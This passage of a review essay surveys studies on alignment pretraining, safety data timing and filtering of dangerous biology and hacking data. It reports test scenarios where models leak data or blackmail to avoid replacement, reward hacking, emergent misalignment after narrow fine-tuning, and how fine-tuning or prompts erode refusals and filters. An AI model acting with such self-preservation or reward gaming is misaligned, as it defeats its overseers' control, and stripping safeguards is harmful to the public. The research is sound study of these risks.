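| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
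| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

With the instruction, the model trained on aligned documents throughout chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, and post-training did not close that gap.

The exception is the model with misaligned documents throughout, which started out slightly worse than the ordinary model but behaved better after post-training. A model's behaviour before post-training is therefore not a reliable guide to its behaviour afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

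### Volume, placement and content

Models given the documents throughout got about 5.5 billion tokens of them. Models given them only late got about 500 million, either spread through midtraining or in a short extra stage afterward, where they made up half of the 1 billion training tokens. After post-training, the model with the extra stage made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model given the documents throughout, which got eleven times as many tokens of them. With the instruction, the two models did equally well.

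The two late models, at 24.2% and 15.2%, differed more from each other than either of these did. They used the same documents, so volume can't explain the difference. The documents in the extra stage were far more concentrated and came closer to post-training, and either factor could matter. The extra stage also added 500 million tokens of ordinary midtraining data, though that seems a less likely cause.

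The change during post-training is at least as relevant to erasure as the final score. Post-training used safety data about risks other than those in the scenarios. It raised the misaligned share by 4 percentage points in the model with aligned documents throughout, by 14 in the one with the extra stage and by 18 in the one with documents in midtraining only. More documents, or earlier ones, may therefore have made the behaviour more persistent, though the final scores hardly show it. But the late models had lower misaligned shares before post-training, which left more room for an increase, and each figure comes from a single training run.

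The content of the documents mattered too. Tice and colleagues also tried 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include kindly AI characters. This improved the scores much less than the late models' 500 million tokens did. The researchers think this may be mostly because the main documents resemble the test questions. The number of alignment tokens is therefore a poor guide to their effect unless they concern the behaviour being measured.

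Average performance on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% in the model with aligned documents throughout, and to 47% in both late models. The first model's score fell from 85% to 74% on an easy science test but stayed at 62% on following instructions. Some of these differences may be chance variation between runs. A full run cost about $35,000 in computing, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat any with a different random seed.

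### Further training, harmless and harmful

Tice and colleagues ran two tests of whether the behaviour survives further training after post-training. The first was benign fine-tuning on 1.86 million conversations (728 million tokens) of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. They measured misaligned choices at intervals during the fine-tuning.

Tice and colleagues report no elasticity because the models generally stayed near their post-training levels. With elasticity, the ordinary model should have gone from about 35% back towards 45%, and the one with misaligned documents throughout from 27% towards 51%. The model with aligned documents should have improved a little, from 13% towards 9%.

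This was a gentle test, though, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice material twice, in midtraining and in supervised fine-tuning, and the Python conversations came from the same project as the rest of the post-training data. Further training on such similar data is unlikely to move the weights far. The models trained without aligned documents also held their levels, so the stability can't be credited to the documents, although Tice and colleagues conclude that alignment pretraining robustly changes a model's final behaviour. If anything, the ordinary model is a small problem for the two-branch proposal, because its modest improvement in post-training survived without extensive alignment data or any deliberate change to the loss landscape. That improvement would have to survive a harsher test before it counted as a counterexample.

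The second test was narrowly harmful fine-tuning. The researchers trained each of the four main models on innocent questions paired with subtly harmful answers, using three separate datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They trained only small added matrices, not the original weights. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

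All four models became broadly misaligned after training on any of the three datasets. The rates varied, but no kind of pretraining did consistently better. After training on the financial data, the model pretrained with aligned documents answered a question about ruling the world by recommending absolute censorship. Misaligned choices in the original scenarios also rose substantially.

This result is harder to reconcile with elasticity. Outside medicine, finance and sport, the model with aligned documents neither returned to aligned behaviour nor ended up less misaligned than the other three. Elasticity predicts at least the second, because pretraining had taught this model how an AI assistant should behave.

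A defender of elasticity could reply that 99% of the pretraining text was ordinary web text, so the model may have returned to the habits of people on the web. That is possible, but the defender would then have to say in advance which part of pretraining a model returns to on each question. Elasticity in the strict sense is about recovery, which Tice and colleagues did not test. A cleaner experiment would be to train all four models on neutral data after the harmful fine-tuning and measure whether the one given aligned documents recovers fastest.

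The result is discouraging for the data branch of the proposal, however that experiment would turn out. The documents were in the corpus from the start of pretraining and did not make the model meaningfully more resistant to narrow fine-tuning. Perhaps 1% of the corpus is still too little, but nobody has tried 10% in this set-up.

### Reinforcement learning and more realistic tests

Choosing between two written options is very different from working through a task with tools, which models this small can't do well. These models also hadn't gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, partly addresses both limitations. The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of either the aligned or the misaligned documents that Tice and colleagues had released.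 A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

On the original two-choice scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on most tests, and both did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents scored higher than the one trained on aligned documents. The three models' average scores on agentic tasks did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make alignment a more prominent topic for the model.

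This may have happened because reinforcement learning erased a broad disposition, or because the documents taught only a narrow one, tied to scenarios like those they describe. OpenAI finds some support for the first explanation, since the effects of the misaligned documents tended to fade over reasoning training. But the gap held steady on the familiar questions and was absent elsewhere, which looks more like the second. If so, more data of the same kind would not obviously help.

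### Documents about a specification or a constitution

Anthropic has had better results with documents about the principles a model should follow, as set out in a model specification or, in Anthropic's case, a constitution. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the effect of such documents with a deliberately trivial example. They trained two copies of a small model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

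They then tried this on a safety problem. The model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Training on documents about a specification and then on ordinary examples of good conduct reduced the rate of misaligned behavior from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion weights and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close. With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same result. But in one of the two models, fine-tuning on enough examples with written reasoning did equally well without the documents.

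In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters to reduce the rate of blackmail in a similar test from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was about blackmail. Fiction worked here, although it had mostly failed for Tice and colleagues. The models were more capable than theirs, and the stories dwelt on the character's reasons for acting, so it's hard to tell which made the difference.

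Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining in situations its safety training does not cover. This explanation resembles elasticity but makes a weaker claim, because it does not require further training to pull the model back towards pretraining. One piece of evidence for it is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

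The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. This does not contradict OpenAI's result, because Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement-learning tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI used tasks unrelated to safety. The Anthropic result shows that the benefits of the documents and later safety training add up. It does not test whether training unrelated to safety would erase the documents' benefit, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

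In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested such a case using reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned more broadly. The researchers trained a model with 70 billion weights on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to hack without concluding that it was a bad actor in general. The model endorsed the belief, even in debate. But after reinforcement learning on flawed tasks, it was broadly misaligned, and its runs scored higher on a combined measure of misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than those of models that had never seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36). Putting a similar message in the prompt during training prevented this broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny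 argue that documents can create a new association, as in the cheese example, but don't easily override one the model already has. If so, that would also help explain why aligned documents gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

### A few conflicting examples against millions of tokens

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the amount of alignment data matters. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. They trained one group of models on documents about clerks who follow the charter. The models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so they couldn't tell from the examples alone which motive was right. The researchers then tested them on cases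 where the charter and the lowest price led to different choices.

After training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, a model with about 110 billion weights followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the lowest price over the charter, this fell to 13%. The 164 examples came to about 80,000 tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the length of the charter documents. (The researchers also give a figure of 45,000 tokens, which seems too low because each example had at least 300.) Similarly, models trained on documents about profit chose the lowest price 92% of the time, but only 46% when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

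Adding more documents did not solve the problem. Baines and colleagues varied the documents from 1 million to 1 billion tokens across three models, and the mix of examples had a larger effect than even large changes in the amount of document text. The 2% figure makes the result sound slightly more surprising than it is, because the other 98% of the examples were neutral between the two motives. The 164 were the only fine-tuning examples relevant to the question, they all favored the same motive, and they came last. The sizes of the datasets do not easily explain this result, but the gradient argument from the two-weight model fits it well.

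The altered model retained its knowledge of the charter, and its answers in conversation favored rules over profit about as often as before, so testing it only with questions would have missed the change. Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence, even without conflicting examples. In a different model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on neutral examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task without written reasoning.

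The setting is artificial, and most of the results come from one run each. The charter was a fictional set of rules that appeared only in midtraining, so it may have been easier to dislodge than values present throughout pretraining.

### Who thinks pretraining is necessary

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* makes the strongest claim, that robust alignment must begin by shaping a model's values "from the very start". It acknowledges that further training can still remove many of the benefits. Tice and colleagues more cautiously present alignment pretraining as a complement to post-training. They think it may not have to begin early, since documents added late worked nearly as well. Baines and colleagues think alignment pretraining helps when post-training is already well specified but doesn't fix poorly specified post-training.

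Opinion outside these groups is divided too. In June 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* asked readers of an online forum to vote on the statement that robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining. One respondent leaned towards agreeing, but thought post-training could plausibly be enough if the pretraining data were fairly neutral. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, called it the wrong question because he does not expect any current approach to alignment to work.

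## Starting safety data early or late in pretraining

Tice and colleagues found that aligned documents worked nearly as well when added late in pretraining, but they used relatively few. In two studies, overlapping teams at Carnegie Mellon University used far more safety data and then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals. The teams varied the kind of safety data in the earlier study and when they began adding it in the later one.

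### Safety data on a much larger scale

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on educational web pages, mathematics, programming questions and synthetic textbooks. They scored the web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context. In one example, a bare caption for a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. The researchers used text with scores of 4 or 5 to create dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and says why. They then turned those dialogues into what they call moral education, articles about the ethics of such requests.

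They also inserted a special warning token at random in 5% of the positions in harmful text, and never in safe text. A model that learns this pattern perfectly should give the token a probability of about 5% in harmful text and close to zero elsewhere, so that probability can serve as a harm detector.

SafeBeam uses this detector while generating answers. Ordinary beam search builds several candidate answers in parallel, one token at a time, and keeps the most likely ones. At each step, SafeBeam also checks how likely each candidate is to continue with the warning token, discards the half for which that probability is highest, and keeps the most likely of the rest. Because it discards only half the candidates, however high their probabilities, some always remain, even if all of them are harmful.

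All the models then went through nearly the same instruction tuning, with refusals making up about a tenth of the data. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, and measured the attack success rate.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Safe text only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% |
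| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens | 8.4% |

Training only on safe text made the model slightly less robust than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think a model that never sees unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. (Filtering out specific hazardous knowledge is instead meant to leave the model unable to help.) Each later addition, such as moral education, lowered the rate but also increased the amount of safety data, so we can't tell from the table how much of each gain came from the content of the added data.

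The result in the last row appears to depend on SafeBeam. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can generate answers without it, so 20.0% is probably the more relevant figure for those models. The rewritten text alone came to more than 100 billion tokens, about eighteen times as many as Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, yet training on a few thousand mathematics problems still brought back a fair number of harmful answers.

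The size of the increase in the rates is a little unclear. Maini and colleagues describe every model as near zero before the mathematics training, but also say that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, which would put its starting point at about 10%. General ability changed little. The average over nine benchmarks was 42.8% with unfiltered text and 42.9% with the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, although the GSM8K score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%.

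Results differed under harmful fine-tuning, which researchers at Tsinghua University tested for *Beyond Safe Data* on the model that Maini and colleagues had released. The attack success rate rose above 75% for both that model and one with ordinary pretraining. With SafeBeam, the released model's rate was still above 60%. The rates were this high even though the researchers had mixed about 30 of each model's own post-training examples into the fine-tuning data as a low-effort form of protection.

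The same researchers also cast doubt on rewriting harmful pretraining text. They built a small synthetic world of drugs and their effects, in which they controlled every fact a model saw. After harmless fine-tuning, models gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time if the harmful text had been deleted and 62.0% if it had been rewritten. Maini and colleagues found the opposite, with fewer harmful answers after rewriting than after deletion. The rewritten synthetic text probably still taught the model which drug caused which harm, with a warning attached, whereas real web text seldom states a harmful fact so plainly.

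### Four starting points

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same 1.7-billion-weight design and safety data throughout, and varied only when the safety data started. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. One had the full set of interventions from the beginning. Two trained on safe text first and switched to the full set after 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth trained on safe text to the end. The researchers also repeated the comparison without the warning tokens.

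They plotted the attack success rates but didn't publish a table of values. The plots run up to 35% for base models (those with no post-training), 6% after instruction tuning and 60% after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Every model looked safe after instruction tuning, whatever its pretraining, and the differences that matter appeared only after the GSM8K fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues used the same recipes, so their figures give a rough idea of the two extremes after fine-tuning on mathematics. Their attack success rate was 43.8% with safe text only. With interventions from the start, it was 20.0% under ordinary decoding and 8.4% with the warning tokens.

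The safest start depended on how the model generated its answers:

| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Prompts optimised to defeat refusals | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues describe the mathematics result in three slightly different ways. Their main text puts the best start under ordinary decoding at roughly 20%, the plot caption puts it at 0% or 20%, and their summary of all the tests puts it at 20% or 60%, so only 20% appears in all three.

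It is harder to tell whether starting at 20% is better than starting at 0%, because each start time seems to have had only one pretraining run. The plots show a spread over five random seeds, but only for ordinary decoding. SafeBeam involves no random sampling and its results have no spread, so the seeds must vary the sampling of answers and not the pretraining. There was probably only one run per start time because each run took six or seven days on 32 processors. The more cautious conclusion is that the model with the 20% start did about as well as the one with the 0% start, or better, after a fifth less training with the interventions.

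Sam and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they did not test. Safety data at the very start may compete with learning the basics of language and leave the model with shallow rules, whereas a model that already has a stable grasp of language may absorb the same data more deeply. SafeBeam instead needs the model to reliably link the warning token with harmful text, and the model gets more practice at this the earlier that training starts.

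The model's internal activity fits the second half of this explanation better than the first. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell safe from harmful text using the model's last-layer activity. It worked best on models that received safety data early in pretraining, especially when the data included warning tokens. If cleaner separation made refusals durable, introducing safety data at 0% of pretraining should also have given clearly better results under ordinary decoding, but it didn't. A model can apparently distinguish harmful text very well and still lose its tendency to refuse.

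Starting safety data early had little downside for harmless requests. Under ordinary decoding, models given the data earlier complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

### Separating timing from amount

In this design an earlier start also means more safety data. If safety text makes up a share $s$ of the mixture once it begins, a run of $N$ tokens in which it begins after a fraction $t$ contains

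$$A = s\,(1-t)\,N$$

tokens of it. Take $s$ to be 10%, purely for illustration. The 0%, 20% and 60% starts then give 60, 48 and 24 billion safety tokens. The later starts also have a longer opening stretch of purely safe text, which might have effects of its own.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that safety did not rise steadily with the number of safety tokens, which suggests that timing matters beyond quantity. This follows only if adding more safety data, with timing held fixed, never makes a model less robust. Maini and colleagues tried warning tokens at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions in harmful text, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. Ji and colleagues found that models with more alignment data fell further under opposing training. If the best amount of safety data is below the maximum, quantity alone could produce the pattern that Sam and colleagues saw.

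The model with the most safety data was not reliably the most durable. This still counts against the simplest version of the case for more data, in which every additional token of safety data makes alignment harder to erase. The amount of data could matter, though, since the models with no safety data in pretraining did badly.

Comparisons between pretraining and post-training have the same confound, because the models that saw safety data earlier also saw more of it. Maini and colleagues found an attack success rate of about 30% after fine-tuning on mathematics when the warning tokens appeared only in instruction tuning, compared with about 8% when they also appeared in pretraining. The second model had seen far more of these tokens, and it seems to have also been trained on the rewritten text and refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* inserted short safety verdicts throughout the training text. Harmful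 fine-tuning quickly erased the habit of writing these verdicts if the model had learned it only in post-training, and much more slowly if the model had also learned it in pretraining. The more durable model also depended on the provider controlling fine-tuning and prompts. Without that control, its attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%.

A cleaner experiment would fix the amount of safety data and vary when it starts. In the illustration above, shares of 4%, 5% and 10% would give all three models 24 billion safety tokens. The safety data would then be more diluted in the early-start model, so a second comparison is needed. It would move a block of fixed length and concentration from the beginning of pretraining to the middle and then to the end. This keeps amount and concentration constant but changes how much ordinary training follows the block. If the early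 start did better in the first comparison and the late block did better in the second, the most likely explanation would be that long exposure helps but models forget safety data that stops too soon. A third set of runs, with the start fixed and the amount varied, would measure the effect of volume directly. Each condition would need several pretraining runs.

Parts of this experiment have been done. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) fixed the total amount of post-training data and moved a share of it into pretraining. Keeping all of it for post-training gave the best performance immediately after that stage, but moving some of it earlier gave the best performance after further fine-tuning. Because the total was fixed, the amount of data cannot explain the gain. However, the models retained ability in the domain of the post-training data, and refusals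 may behave differently.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, came closer to testing a block of safety data at different points in pretraining. They made six copies of one partly pretrained model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens before instruction tuning, equal to between 0.1% and 1% of the earlier pretraining. After identical instruction tuning, the copies scored within about one point of one another on following instructions, refusals and general ability. But they ended up very different after the same further training, whether by preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Safety text protected a model only if it came in those last 500 million tokens, and four of the six copies gained little or no protection.

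This is compatible with Sam and colleagues' results, because their three models with safety interventions received them for different lengths of time but were all still receiving them when pretraining ended. Together, the two studies suggest that the end of pretraining may matter more than the beginning, at least for ordinary decoding.

Lu and colleagues' result also makes it hard to treat extensive data and a changed loss landscape as separate remedies. The protective dataset was small and had almost no visible effect on behaviour after instruction tuning. But if two models behave alike and the same training changes them differently, the loss landscape around their weights must differ in some way. In that case, a small, well-timed dataset had the effect that the proposal attributes to a landscape method.

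*Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a research funding proposal on Manifund, describes a larger test. The applicants would pause pretraining after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the tokens, train on the same alignment data at each point and then resume. They would repeat the pretraining with two random seeds and the alignment training with four, at a total cost of about $770,000. All the models in the second phase would go through full post-training, including reinforcement learning, so the experiment could show how timing affects how well alignment survives post-training. Only the best-performing intervention and one comparison model would then go through harmless and harmful fine-tuning, so the experiment would not measure how timing affects the results of those tests.

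## Removing dangerous material from pretraining data

Instead of adding alignment data, a developer can remove dangerous text from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns what later training might otherwise bring back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology related to biological weapons. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on the subject, then trained them on the removed material to see how much they would learn.

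### The filter and the test

The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on sensitive biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data without further checks. A small classifier then estimates whether each remaining document concerns the sensitive topics. The list caught about 98% of the sensitive documents in two test sets, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless, which is why the classifier is useful. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

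The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes everything the list flags, 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 5.0% of documents. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones trained on a little of their data twice.

To measure the models' knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions. The first drops the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. The second never shows the options together and checks which answer the model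 assigns the highest probability.

| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options scored separately | General ability (four benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance when they couldn't compare the answer options, but removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when they could. Some of the remaining lead may be skill at multiple-choice tests. There also wasn't much knowledge to remove, because the researchers stopped scaling up training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original test. It scored 53%, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, a popular open model of similar size.

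Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The weak filter even seems to have improved it, but nearly all of that gain comes from one benchmark, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues report the unfiltered model's score on that benchmark as 47.1% in one place and 51.9% in another, so the gain may well be noise.

### Training on the missing material

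The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the sensitive topics twice, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models' scores stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards added in post-training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics and leaves it unchanged on others. Before any further training, it worked as well as filtering. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

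Elasticity would predict that contrast. Circuit breaking suppresses the knowledge from pretraining but leaves it in the weights, so the model can return to it. Filtering reduces the share of pretraining data that works against the safeguard without changing the total amount, so $k$, the ratio of pretraining to alignment data, stays about the same. But the result can also be explained without elasticity, because encyclopedia articles on unrelated subjects can't teach a model facts it never learned.

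Fine-tuning on the sensitive papers supplies the missing facts, so this test instead measures how fast a model learns a subject from a given set of texts. The strong filter had removed about 34 million documents from pretraining alone. Many were probably harmless, but the unfiltered model had still learned from far more text on the subject than the 24,453 papers contain, which may be why the filtered models didn't catch up.

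A more direct measure is how much fine-tuning it takes to catch up completely. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared filtering out whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. They also tested unlearning, which fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its internal activity on the unwanted topic.

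In the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents and report an advantage of more than ten times over post-training safeguards. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in subject, model size and unlearning method, but the 1.5-fold result makes it risky to assume that filtering generally gives a tenfold advantage. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned at only one learning rate (the size of the training steps), and the defences might rank differently at others.

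O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms, since someone who can run a hundred can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect finding good data to be harder, and point out that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding protective data. They had a language model rewrite the sensitive papers to make the biology wrong, then mixed the results into the midtraining data. The false papers slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but they gave no convincing benefit beyond filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-related text, even when false, helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

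### Larger models

Filtering seems to hold back learning more in larger models. Rathi and Radford measure the effect by how much ordinary training would give a model the same loss. This is easier to interpret than the loss itself because reducing a loss from 10 to 9 takes much less training than reducing it from 3 to 2, as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out. Rathi and Radford's largest model with medical tokens removed predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both effects were weaker in smaller models.

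Resistance to fine-tuning, by contrast, fell as models grew. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their pretraining. Resistance fell more slowly with filtering than with unlearning, but a very large filtered model might still recover the knowledge with a trivial amount of fine-tuning compared with its original training.

Anthropic has also pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In posts on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) says that this work reached the same broad conclusion as his own. He adds that both are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

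In a far larger example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material on hacking while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion weights. This is not a replication, because any security text in the original pretraining had already affected the model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, and Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security data from midtraining and reinforcement learning.

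On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a version trained with the dangerous material left in solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

The late start may explain part of this, but hacking knowledge is also harder to filter out than virology. Finding a flaw in a program uses much the same skills as writing and debugging one, and Moonshot deliberately kept its general coding data. A reader of O'Brien's posts raised the broader problem that a capable model might work out dangerous facts from ordinary physics and chemistry, and that preventing this would require damaging its general knowledge or reasoning. Models with 6.9 billion weights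 are probably too weak to test this.

### Missing knowledge and trained disposition

A model that lacks the knowledge to do something harmful may still try to do it. After chat training, Rathi and Radford's filtered models mostly tried to answer the medical questions and got them wrong. One answer linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. O'Brien and colleagues' main models had no instruction tuning, so those experiments tested only the models' knowledge.

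Alignment is mostly about what a model does with its knowledge, which is much harder to shape by deleting data. To refuse a request, a model has to recognise it and decline. Honesty is even harder to produce this way, because a model that knows a fact could still state the opposite even if a developer could delete every lie from the web. When Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI from pretraining, misaligned choices after post-training fell only slightly.

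Removing bad examples can even make a model harder to correct. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied how much text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, went into pretraining. Models that saw more of it wrote more toxic text by default. A prompt reduced the toxicity, as did steering, which shifts the model's internal activity as it writes. With either technique, a model pretrained on 10% toxic data was less toxic than one pretrained on clean data. One toxicity score for the 10% model fell from 49.5 to 29.1 with the prompt and to 16.3 with weak steering. This is evidence that exposure makes a model easier to correct, but it doesn't show whether the correction would survive fine-tuning, because neither technique trains the weights.

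Maini and colleagues also found that their model trained only on safe text was less robust than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on two of the Maini models, one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text and one trained on unfiltered data. The filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered model, and considerably easier to manipulate with prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

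O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the filter removes. Precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, and a model that never sees those documents lacks the facts. Toxicity and willingness to comply don't depend on particular facts, so a model can pick them up from many kinds of text, and some exposure may help it learn what to avoid. In *Beyond Safe Data*, deletion worked better than rewriting in a synthetic world of drugs, which fits this idea because the harmful content consisted of specific facts. But nobody in these studies filtered both kinds of content from the same model's training data, and the toxicity and biology experiments also differ in model size and tests.

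A model that knows little about a subject can sometimes still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed from its pretraining data refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. But the model with medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

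Rathi and Radford think the first model had an easy task because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to recognise this way, since it mostly uses ordinary words. Their filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble allowing one topic while refusing the other. If unfamiliarity triggers the refusals, fine-tuning on medical text would presumably weaken them as the model learned the subject.

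Filtering is nearly a counterexample to the two-branch proposal. The filtered biology models kept a safety property through a good deal of further training, without alignment data or a deliberate change to the loss landscape. But that property was a lack of dangerous knowledge, and the proposal is about alignment. A defender could also say that different pretraining data must have produced a different landscape, but this is true of any change to the data, so it doesn't help decide between the branches.

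### Dangerous information in the prompt

Filtering also fails if the user supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of sensitive papers and put each abstract in the prompt with its question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made models, including filtered ones, much worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods cover different weaknesses. None of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

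This weakness can be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect the model to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users. If the weights are public, anyone can connect the model to whatever data they like.

In 2025 they played down that risk, arguing that someone with the relevant papers or a search tool could read the information directly and would gain little from the model. By autumn 2026 O'Brien had changed his mind. He can already code and write, yet AI agents help him get much more done, so he no longer thinks a model adds little for someone who already has the information. He now thinks that filtering alone is insufficient for models with public weights and worries that his paper was too optimistic. He wants developers of these models to invest in ways to stop a model from learning dangerous material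 later or reasoning about it in a prompt. He thinks this depends more on new science than on scaling up known techniques, and he expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

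## The curvature account of why fine-tuning erodes safety

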